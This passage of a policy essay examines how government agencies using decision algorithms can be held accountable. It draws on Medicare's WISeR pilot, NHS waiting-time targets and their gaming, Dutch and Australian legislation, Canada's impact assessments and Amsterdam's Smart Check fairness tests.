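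The dispute in Congress was also about procedure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS's notice launching WISeR was a rule, so CMS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO called it a rule because the new procedures could change which claims Medicare pays, even with the same coverage criteria (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026), so it did not need to know whether anyone's health had suffered.

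Senate Democrats then tried to end the programme but lost on a party-line vote, TechTarget reports. A House committee had voted in June to stop its funding, but the bill still had to pass both chambers, as National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) explains. WISeR continues. According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, internal documents suggest that CMS still plans to add treatments, although Abe Sutton, who directs the responsible CMS centre, said in June that it was not considering changes to the list.

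Outsiders know much of this because of the lawsuit. EFF obtained the contracts, the audit rules and the estimates by Medicare's Office of the Actuary of the programme's potential impact. On 27 October it released over 800 more pages, which *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presents as evidence of further problems. EFF is a party to the dispute and opposes the programme as it stands, but it has published the records, so anyone can check its summaries against them.

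### Fewer treatments, but which ones?

The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* on 26 October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used health records of more than 310 million patients to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted treatments. They used a *difference-in-differences* design. If use falls from 100 to 80 in the trial states and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 15, because the other 5 would probably have happened anyway. The method assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the trial.

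Steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months after the launch compared with the two years before it, and the other targeted treatments fell by 19.5%. HealthDay (2026) reports monthly falls of 109.6 and 56.3 patient visits. If these are averages for each state, the total is roughly 6,000 fewer visits in these records across six states and six months.

Neprash and Barnett also checked treatments that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did, and found no significant change. That makes it fairly likely that prior authorisation caused the fall. But the effect faded. For injections, it shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted, or the companies may have fixed early faults. Some patients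 may also have had their injections later.

So the study does well at attributing the drop in treatments to WISeR, but it measures only how many treatments are missing. Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Each missing injection lowers the count by one, whether it would have done nothing or let someone sleep. The count also combines treatments that a company refused with those that doctors never requested because of the paperwork.

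Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, treats the fall in use as a reduction in low-value care because everything on the list is reputed to be low-value, while accepting that some patients might benefit. Nobody knows whether those patients were the ones who went without, so the fall alone does not show that the care avoided was of low value.

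### Two screens with the same savings

Suppose two companies each refuse 1,000 treatments and all the refusals stand. The first company's screen refuses 900 wasteful treatments and 100 necessary ones. The second's refuses 300 wasteful and 700 necessary. At $2,000 a treatment and with the 3% deduction, CMS records savings of $1.94 million for each company. A difference-in-differences study would find the same fall in use for both.

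The companies' own data may not help either. A company can find out how approved patients did, but not what the treatment would have done for patients who never had it. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, because the past decision determined which cases have a known result, or "label". Courts have the same problem, since a judge can learn whether a released defendant came back for trial, but not whether a jailed one would have.

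More data of the same kind won't solve this. If the second company trains its software on another million approved patients, the company will learn more about patients like them but nothing about the 700. Case review, in which qualified people make fresh decisions on a sample of past cases, could find some of the 700, but the reviewers see only the file. If a doctor has described a patient's condition badly, a necessary treatment can look wasteful to everyone who reads the request.

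Exempting reliable doctors can even make the error worse. CMS has explored exempting doctors who have at least 90% of their requests approved, but under the second screen, a doctor who asks mostly for necessary treatments might never qualify.

### Approving some refusals at random

Finding out requires approving some of the treatments that the screen would have refused. Each company would first record its decision. A lottery run by someone outside the company would then turn 100 of every 1,000 refusals into approvals, and an evaluator would follow up all 1,000 patients. Because chance alone would decide which refusals were overturned, the approved and refused patients should be similar in other respects, including those nobody recorded.

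Suppose that a necessary treatment always relieves the patient's pain, a wasteful one has no effect, and 20% of patients get better without treatment. Under both screens, 20% of the refused patients will recover. Among the 100 whom the lottery approved, the results differ:

- With the first screen, 10 patients need the treatment and recover. Of the other 90, 18 recover anyway, so the total is 28%.
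- With the second screen, 70 need the treatment and recover, and 6 of the other 30 recover anyway, for a total of 76%.

The treatment therefore adds 8 percentage points in the first group and 56 in the second. With samples of this size, each estimate could be off by about 9 points in either direction. That is precise enough to distinguish the screens, but not to establish whether the first screen refused any necessary treatments. The treatments cost about $200,000 for every 1,000 refusals, and the follow-up is an additional cost.

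The lottery only reverses refusals, so it denies nobody a treatment they would otherwise have received. That makes it easier to defend than random refusal, although one can still object that it treats similar people differently. A stronger objection is that some approved patients will have an unnecessary procedure, and procedures have risks. An evaluator could reasonably leave out the riskiest procedures and ask patients for consent. Medicare generally isn't allowed to pay for care that isn't medically necessary, so CMS would probably need legal authority for the test.

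The companies also must not know in advance which refusals the lottery will reverse, or they could refuse more carefully in those cases. Some refused patients will get the treatment anyway, by resubmitting or by paying for it, so the evaluator has to compare patients by their lottery result, whatever treatment they later received. A hundred patients are far too few to detect a rare but fatal harm. The lottery also includes only people whose doctors made a request, so if many doctors have stopped asking, it may leave out the largest group of people who lost necessary care.

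WISeR may already have produced a rougher version by accident. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until it was ready, according to records EFF obtained. If it did, an evaluator could now run those early requests through the finished process, identify the ones it would have refused, and compare those patients with similar patients it refused later. The answer would be less reliable, because patients were not assigned to the groups at random and doctors may have changed what they request. But the treatments have already happened, so nobody would have to approve anything new.

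A lottery is harder for the home-support agency. Of 1,000 people chosen at random for extra hours, only about 80 would have wrongly low awards, so any effect on falls would probably be too small to see. The agency would do better to hold the lottery among people it has reason to worry about, such as those who live alone. But with a fixed budget, the extra hours have to come from somebody else, so the agency can no longer say that nobody loses.

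### Outcomes that people dispute

Follow-up can help only with outcomes that are *unmeasured*, like the pain of a patient whose injection a company refused. Someone could phone the patient three months later and ask. Other outcomes are *disputed*, meaning people disagree about what they are worth. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the institution reports that it has no accepted measure.

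One way to separate them is to ask whether people would still disagree if they had complete information. Money Talks News describes a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma who had been having a back injection every three months for years. After he was told that he needed approval, he drove a total of ten hours to get an injection. Suppose a perfect study found that each injection gives a man like him ten weeks of moderate relief and no lasting improvement. He might call that excellent value and a taxpayer might call it waste, even if they agreed on all the facts.

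The word "wasteful" in the example of the two screens hides this problem. Some of the 900 refused treatments might do nothing for anyone, while others bring a small benefit at a high price. The lottery can estimate the benefit, but somebody still has to decide how much benefit justifies $2,000. Medicare's coverage rules already contain many such decisions, and the body that wrote the rules should have to defend them, not a company that follows them.

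Agencies can go wrong by confusing unmeasured outcomes with disputed ones. An agency that treats an unmeasured outcome as a matter of opinion has an excuse never to measure it. If it treats a disputed outcome as a gap in the data, it may commission study after study while the algorithm applies one side's answer. The home-support agency has to deal with both kinds of outcome. It can find out how many people fall when they get fewer hours, but whoever decides what home support is for has to decide whether an hour of company should count as help when another person could use that hour for a bath.

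## Choosing between accountability by numbers and accountability by explanation

A committee that oversees the home-support agency could ask how many decisions the agency made on time. It could also ask why the algorithm counts a bath as help but not an hour of company. The agency can answer the first question with a number, but it has to answer the second with an argument. Committees have little time, and officials focus most on whatever can get them into trouble, so it matters a good deal whether an accountability arrangement relies on numbers or arguments.

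*The Limits of Accounting-Based Accountability in Education (and Far Beyond)* (Honig and Pritchett, 2019), a paper on public services in poorer countries, names both kinds of accountability. *Accounting-based accountability* relies on what people can count and verify. *Account-based accountability* relies on a person's explanation of what they did, why they did it and why it was right. A process server, who delivers court papers, can answer for the job by proving that the papers arrived. A judge has to do more than turn up on time and finish trials. Judges write opinions that give their reasons, and other judges, review boards and the public can scrutinise those reasons.

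### The argument against relying on numbers

Honig and Pritchett accept that a post office can run almost entirely on numbers, because an outsider can verify nearly everything that matters about delivering letters. They call such work logistics. Their argument is about work like teaching, where much of what makes someone good at the job, such as noticing that a child has lost confidence, is never recorded in a database.

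If managers control teachers through the database anyway, teachers put their effort into what it records, like the caseworker who stops telephoning applicants once the agency pays her per decision. Close monitoring also makes staff feel that nobody trusts them, so some stop caring and some of the best leave, and the resulting workforce does need monitoring. Honig and Pritchett conclude that numbers should be one part of an explanation. They want organisations to get people used to explaining themselves to colleagues and the public before adding more measurement.

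They begin with a trial that seems to count against their argument. The Indian charity Seva Mandir put cameras with time stamps in its informal schools and paid teachers by attendance. Absence fell from 42% to 21%, and test scores rose enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The same charity then helped monitor nurses at public clinics in Rajasthan. Attendance rose at first, but people soon found ways round the controls, and attendance ended up lower in the monitored areas than in the others. In a third trial, at other Indian health centres, monitoring improved attendance among staff other than doctors. But staff were less satisfied, the centres had more trouble filling vacancies, and some patients moved to private clinics.

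So monitoring attendance can succeed or fail depending on who runs it and where. The trials do not establish that cameras would drive out good teachers in the long run, which is one of Honig and Pritchett's main reasons for opposing them even where they work. Their historical evidence is weaker. American 17-year-olds averaged 285 on a national reading test in 1971 and 287 in 2012, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about two million-fold. Cheaper computing clearly didn't transform reading. But American schools hardly had to answer for test results before the 1990s, according to Gill, Lerner and Meosky in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, so we can learn little about accountability by numbers from much of that period. Gill and colleagues also report that most field studies of high-stakes testing suggest gains in at least some schools, grades and subjects, and Honig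 and Pritchett themselves needed test scores to make their case.

### What numbers do well

Suppose the home-support agency's caseworkers had to write a proper justification of every decision, and each justification took half an hour. The writing would take 50,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 31 of the 200 caseworkers, and somebody would still have to read the justifications. A computer can count late decisions in seconds. Even Honig and Pritchett say that accounting-based accountability is the cheapest to run and the easiest to extend to a large organisation.

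Numbers also let outsiders make comparisons. A member of parliament who knows nothing about home care can see that one district takes 20 days to decide and another takes 60. The manager of the slower district may explain its special difficulties at length, but the explanation doesn't change the 40-day difference.

A target can also be fairer to the manager, who at least knows what counts as success. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the alternative as a "double-bind", where officials have to pursue conflicting goals that nobody has fully stated, so they fail whatever they do.

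### Hospital targets in England

English hospitals provide a large test of these advantages. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for a planned admission, and that the limit would fall in steps to six months by 2005. It published each hospital's results and a rating of zero to three stars. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals did badly, and gained more freedom if they did well. Critics called this "targets and terror". Scotland had the same kind of health service, but kept a loosely enforced 12-month guarantee until 2003 and had no comparable penalties.

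In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared England and Scotland from 1997/98 to 2003/04 using difference-in-differences, the method used to study WISeR. The share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data used. They estimate that the policy cut the share waiting over six months by about 20% in relative terms, over nine months by 35%, and over a year by 60%.

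With only two countries to compare, anything else that changed in one of them after 2000 could have affected the result. But the effect remained, though it was generally smaller, when Propper and colleagues allowed for health spending, staffing or population health. To check whether hospitals had falsified their waiting lists, they also used the waiting times in hospital discharge records. Managers had less reason to tamper with these records because neither government used them to check the targets. The records gave almost the same estimate as the published lists, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

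Scotland's published figures were the more misleading of the two. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people there were waiting for treatment, but 28% had a code that excluded them from the published count, for example because they had turned down an offered treatment date. Hardly anyone in the published count had waited more than a year, but the share averaged about 12% over the whole period when the excluded patients were included. An MP who compared the two countries' official figures would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

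The Scottish comparison can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the penalties. A comparison with Wales helps a little. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that the main difference between England and Wales after 2001 was how they treated hospitals that failed. Bevan and Hood report that by March 2003, 16% of people on Welsh waiting lists had waited more than a year, compared with virtually nobody in England. The penalties therefore probably mattered.

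Emergency departments had a separate four-hour limit. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, an economic study whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), estimates that the limit shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. This crude target seems to have saved lives even though it distorted some medical decisions and led doctors to admit more patients for expensive inpatient care.

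### How hospitals met the targets

Bevan and Hood found extensive *gaming* in the same regime, meaning that organisations either met a target in ways that defeated its purpose or neglected work the target didn't cover.

| Target | Reported result | What investigators also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The slowest services improved from about 40% to nearly 70% in three years | A third of services had "corrected" some times to under 8 minutes |
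| Patients spend less than 4 hours in emergency departments | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals cancelled operations during the measurement period, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| New eye patients get an appointment within a time limit | A major hospital met the limit | It delayed follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years |

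In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Some patients will have misremembered, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

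Some of the distortion lasted. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes services that sent several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived within eight minutes. Controllers then stood down one in four vehicles before arrival.

These findings are compatible with real improvements. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues 2010) found that English hospitals had cut waits without neglecting less closely monitored work or discharging patients in worse health. Gwyn Bevan, who co-wrote the paper on gaming, argued three years later in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements in care.

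The target for planned admissions probably worked because a long wait itself harms the patient, and several sets of records contain the dates. Ambulance services could more easily change a response time by a few seconds in their own logs. The government also announced the limits years in advance, which may have helped because English hospitals then gained nothing by holding back. Soviet factory managers, by contrast, learned not to beat their targets by much, because planners based next year's target on this year's output.

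A time limit for deciding home support applications resembles the target for planned admissions, because people suffer while they wait and know when they applied. But the agency could meet the limit by making careless decisions, which far fewer people would notice than a delay.

### Does having to explain improve decisions?

The most relevant evidence from outside hospitals comes from foreign aid. Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examines when aid agencies should control projects tightly from headquarters. According to a summary by Honig and Pritchett, strict targets are sometimes best for building a road or delivering antiretroviral drugs. But they say agencies do better to rely on the judgement of staff on the spot when local conditions are unpredictable or good results are hard to verify, because tight reporting harmfully crowds out that judgement. Honig is summarising his own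 book here, and agencies don't assign projects to tight or loose control at random. The evidence also supports giving staff freedom, but it doesn't show that they should have to explain how they use it.

Psychologists have tested more directly how having to explain a decision affects people. They ask some people to answer for how they reached a decision and others for how it turned out. A review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which Gill and colleagues use as their framework, found few benefits from holding people accountable for outcomes. People judged this way may persist with a failing choice because they have already invested in it, and stress can make difficult decisions harder.

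Tetlock and colleagues later got a less one-sided result from a forecasting tournament. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and their lead grew over time. Those who answered for their methods were better at passing on useful knowledge, and those who answered for both got some of each benefit. Answering for results was probably so useful because forecasters soon find out whether a prediction was right. The home-support agency can't count on the same benefit because it doesn't find out whether an award was right.

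This research is easy to misapply because "process" has two meanings. In the experiments, people who are accountable for their process have to justify their reasoning to someone. In government, process accountability often means that an inspector checks whether people completed each step, which in Honig and Pritchett's terms is accounting. An agency that responds to this research with a longer checklist has therefore misapplied it.

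### Rituals, professionals and good talkers

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that checking can become a ritual. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has procedures for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce the right paperwork. Explanations can become a ritual too. If the home-support agency has to justify its algorithm every year, it may well end up resubmitting the previous year's justification with new dates.

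English hospitals had plenty of ritual but too little checking. Bevan and Hood cite a count of nearly 20 bodies that regulated or assessed health care besides the main ones, yet none of them systematically checked the waiting times on which managers' jobs depended. So the answer to Power isn't necessarily less checking. Bevan and Hood recommend independent checks of the data, some of them unpredictable, and in-person visits. They mention research on American and Australian nursing homes, where inspectors got a useful tip-off from a member of staff on almost every visit.

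In her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that detailed targets pushed professionals to serve the people who set the targets and distracted them from patients and pupils. She called for "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their work to people who have enough time and experience to judge it, and who then report what they find.

One difficulty with O'Neill's proposal is that experienced people may share their profession's blind spots. In the 1990s a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol had very high mortality. The unit did not try to hide the evidence, and some of its staff were distressed, but it still took a national scandal to deal with the problem. O'Neill's defenders can reply that the unit needed experienced judges from outside. That seems right, but such people are scarce, so a forum can use them only for the most important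 questions.

Explanation also favours people who are good at it. A confident director with a communications team will usually give a better account than a tired caseworker, and both will do better than an applicant who struggles with forms. A plausible manner can hide crimes as well as poor work. The English family doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, while his colleagues and patients mostly trusted him. Bevan and Hood cite an analysis of historical data which found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. They add that he would probably have kept his killings below the alarm threshold if he had known it.

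Explanations can hide bias even when everyone is honest. Suppose caseworkers reduce the awards of people who live alone and write down a sensible reason each time, such as that a woman's neighbour does her shopping or that a man would rather cook for himself. Every reason may be true, yet people who live alone get an average of nine hours a week, while others with the same answers about their health get eleven. This gap can be seen only by comparing the two groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the American hospital algorithm through a similar comparison, and no explanation of a single patient's score would have revealed it.

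The two-hour difference might still have a good explanation. For example, some of the other households may contain two people who both need help, and the agency may record their hours together. Bevan and Hood use a borrowed phrase to describe most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", because the indicators show that something needs investigating but don't measure how good or bad it is. Penalising the agency for the gap would be premature, but the committee has good reason to make the director explain it.

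### Which form suits which work

Almost every successful organisation that Honig and Pritchett describe combines accountability by numbers with accountability by explanation. The American army counts its equipment, but its officers also have to explain what they did after a battle. Elite universities count publications, and committees of academics also read and argue about the work. The balance depends largely on what a forum can observe, so the table uses Wilson's distinction between outputs and outcomes.

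| What the forum can observe | Main form | What to count | What to have explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and outcomes, as in delivering post | Numbers | Results against a target, with independent checks of the data | Missed targets, and any harm that the target leaves out |
| Outputs only, as in home support | Explanation, with firm numbers for simple duties | Delays, payments, and differences between groups | Why these outputs should be good for people |
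| Outcomes only, as with an army at war | Numbers for results, with explanation of how they came about | Results against a fair comparison | The part played by luck or difficult conditions, and any methods that nobody saw |
| Neither, as in much of teaching | Explanation to experienced outsiders and the people affected | Basic duties such as attendance and spending | The reasons for decisions in particular cases |

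The table applies as it stands when people agree on what a good outcome is. When they disagree, every row, including the first, also requires an explanation of the goal. Deciding how many hours to award belongs in the second row, but paying care providers belongs in the first, so the committee should hold the agency to a target for those payments.

When an agency is held accountable by both numbers and explanation, it tends to neglect everything except the numbers with penalties attached. The committee should therefore attach automatic penalties only to duties that it can verify well, and keep those penalties modest. It shouldn't set targets for the number of complaints or for the gap between groups, because the agency could reduce complaints by making the form harder to find and close the gap by cutting the hours of people who live with others.

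Using an algorithm makes explanation easier in one respect. When 200 caseworkers decided every case themselves, their reasons were spread over 100,000 decisions. Now a small number of choices affect every decision, such as which proxy to use, how to word the questionnaire and how the algorithm responds when money runs short. If there are 12 such choices, the committee can question the agency about all of them in six days, at half a day each. The director and the designers should answer for these choices because they made them. A caseworker can say that the algorithm recommended nine hours, but she can't justify the recommendation.

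Suppose the committee asks the director why people who live alone get nine hours and others get eleven. She replies that the algorithm closely follows the awards of earlier assessors. That explains where the nine hours came from, but not why nine hours are enough for a man who has nobody to help him out of the bath. The committee should ask what evidence persuaded the agency that past awards were adequate, which other measures it rejected, and what finding would make it change the algorithm. The last answer is especially valuable because the committee can check it. She might say that the agency would replace the proxy if visiting nurses found more unmet need among people who live alone. The committee could then arrange the visits and recall her once the nurses report.

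## Deciding whether the system may be used and what it should aim at

By the time a committee asks the director about nine hours and eleven, her agency has bought the software, retrained 200 caseworkers and probably promised the savings to the finance ministry. It is much easier to refuse a system before anyone has spent the money. Six decisions should come first, in this order:

1. May the agency use software for these decisions at all? The legislature should decide, since otherwise the agency sets the limits of its own power.
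2. What is the system for? The legislature should state the aim in the law. If it leaves a word like "enough" open, the minister should define it in public, because otherwise the designer who picks the proxy will define it in private.
3. Which mistakes matter most, and who should bear them? The minister should choose, after hearing from the designers, who know which trade-offs are possible, and from the people who will live with the result.
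4. Would something else work better, including no system? The project team can prepare the comparison, but someone outside it should judge, because the team has an interest in the answer.
5. Who answers for the system? The director should name one senior official and give that person the power to switch it off.
6. When does the permission end? Whoever gave it should set the date, so that carrying on takes a fresh decision.

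### Legal authority

A statute may not be enough by itself. Dutch legislation authorised SyRI (System Risk Indication), a system that combined records from different public bodies, including tax and benefits data, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

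The judges accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim and did not rule out such systems in general. But Article 8 requires a fair balance between the benefit and the intrusion, and the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret and didn't tell people when SyRI flagged them. The court therefore couldn't verify how the system worked, or whether it treated people as suspects because they were poor or had a migrant background. The government did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Still, anyone who drafts an authorisation in Europe should assume that the law itself has to give people a way to check the system.

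Australia has recently passed a much broader law. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) spends over $50 billion a year on support for disabled people. A bill introduced in May 2026 allowed the head of the agency that runs the scheme to automate many of its decisions. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, point to a clause that covered decisions involving discretion, an "evaluative judgment" or the forming of a state of mind. They knew of no precedent for it in Australian law.

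They contrast this with a benefit that goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a specified database. A computer can check the list as well as a person, and faster. But no list shows how much help a particular woman needs to live as she wishes, so someone has to weigh her circumstances. UTS (2026) warned that the bill would let software decide people's support needs and their access to funding.

The government described the power more narrowly. The Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives processing claims and payments as examples of what computers would do. Faster payments would help people, and the agency may well plan nothing more for now. But the clause is broad enough to let a later chief executive go much further without asking Parliament.

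Disabled people's groups tried to change the bill. People with Disability Australia asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making in its *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Instead, the House of Representatives required the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's August amendments, and none of them concerns automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026), and it has since become law.

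Seven days gives people enough time to read about a system but not to stop it. Brennan and colleagues proposed that the law generally forbid automating discretion unless doing so clearly benefits the person affected. That seems better than a complete ban or unrestricted permission. Software could then approve an obvious case at once, but a person would have to decide any refusal that required judgement.

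Safeguards are also harder to withdraw when a statute requires them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, report that a 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI use and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

### Policy made in software

A legislature can settle the rules and still lose control of how they work in practice. Examiners who make the first decision on American disability claims must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through a five-step test set by regulation and generates the official explanation that judges later read. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a software update that stopped examiners from using one provision, Rule 204.00, to direct a decision, even though the agency had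 not changed the regulation.

This example is ambiguous. The agency said it made the update to prevent examiners from using the rule inadvertently, so the update may only have stopped a legal mistake. A court would find it hard to tell, because if the software doesn't offer a line of reasoning, that reasoning never appears in the file, and nothing prompts the judge to ask why it is missing.

Talbert's other example is stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people, and the agency removed the tool's option to recommend release. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. No legislature voted on the change, and the agency did not use *rulemaking*, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers public comments.

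Talbert would look for software that officials must use in decisions about benefits or liberty, that limits the lawful reasons they can consider, and that shapes the record a court sees. Agencies should disclose how such software works and consider rulemaking for major changes, though he doesn't want rulemaking for every new screen. The home-support agency's software would meet this test if its form had nowhere to record that a man has nobody to help him out of the bath.

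The agency could also make policy through a single number, the weight its objective gives to awards that are too low. Suppose its designers can choose between two settings. The tight one makes 8,000 awards too low and 4,000 too high, while the generous one makes 5,000 too low and 10,000 too high. If the objective counts all mistakes equally, the tight setting scores better, with a total of 12,000 against 15,000. If it counts an award that is too low as three times as bad as one that is too high, the totals are 28,000 and 25,000, so the generous setting scores better, as it does for any weight above two.

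The data cannot determine that weight, and leaving it at one is itself a choice. The generous setting also costs more, so the decision belongs to a minister who can defend it to parliament.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Some researchers think there should be a presumption against a whole class of systems, those used for *predictive optimisation*. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, define this as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Courts do this when they use a score for the risk of reoffending to decide who stays in jail before trial.

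Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential applications, and found that the same seven problems affected all of them:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A defendant may be likely to miss a court date, but a text reminder might solve that without jail.
- The data measure something other than what matters, such as arrests in place of crimes.
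- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
- Accuracy differs between groups, and technical corrections don't fully repair this.
- A proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the time and money that the system was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

Good evidence on the limits of prediction comes from *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020), in which 160 teams used detailed data on thousands of American families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or an eviction. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

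Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems fail by the standards developers use to justify them, which are accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They want developers to carry the burden of proof, and they provide questions for anyone judging a proposal. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers similar questions about whether a tool measures what its users think it measures.

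The best reply is that human decisions have many of the same flaws. A judge who refuses bail is also predicting the future, from fewer past cases and with prejudices that nobody has measured. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated that an algorithm could prevent up to about a quarter of the crime committed by defendants awaiting trial, without jailing more people. Although the estimate came from a simulation that had to deal with the selective labels problem, it is a serious result.

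Another reply is that the flaws matter less when the system only offers something. If a model wrongly predicts that someone will miss an appointment, they get an unnecessary reminder. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its algorithms, asked why the city didn't build one to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

These replies defeat the case for a general ban, but they leave the burden of proof where Wang and colleagues put it. An agency that says its caseworkers are just as biased as the algorithm should have to test them too. Such a test would miss that an applicant can tell a caseworker something no form asked about. The home-support algorithm falls outside the strict definition because it copies past awards rather than predicting anyone's future. But its proxy may still be wrong for people who live alone, and appeals will cost money.

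### Impact assessments

Canada's federal government makes its departments ask such questions before they automate a decision about a member of the public. Under a directive that took effect in 2019, the project team completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that works as follows:

1. The team answers questions about the project, the algorithm, the type of decision, its effects on people and the data. Riskier answers earn more points.
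2. It then answers questions about precautions, such as whom it consulted and how it checks the data.
3. If the precautions earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives an impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, level II to 50%, level III to 75%, and level IV covers the rest.
5. The level determines the department's duties. Expert review begins at level II, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.
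6. The department publishes the result, and updates it before launch and when the system changes.

Suppose the home-support algorithm has a risk score of 54%, which puts it at level III. Good marks for precautions lower the score to about 46% and move the system to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The people who want to launch the system also report its precautions.

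Ignorance is probably a greater danger than dishonesty. The home-support team would truthfully answer that its training data came from earlier awards, because it doesn't know that those awards were too low for people who live alone. Asking whom a team consulted also doesn't give an objection any more weight. Someone also has to check that departments do what the rules require. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of American public records that could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

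An assessment forces a team to write down its assumptions while they are easy to change and gives outsiders something to question, but it can't replace a test on real cases.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam completed several assessments and then tested its system. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to do the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

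The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of those cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The training cases were therefore an unusual group.

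The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The results, converted to 1,000 applicants in each group, depend on what one means by fair:

| Result | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
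| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but the fourth showed that flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. A model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four measures if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. City officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but they made it long before the elected city council heard about the project.

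By this measure non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse, and people with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. After the city changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, the gap between nationalities almost vanished, but the model became less fair to parents.

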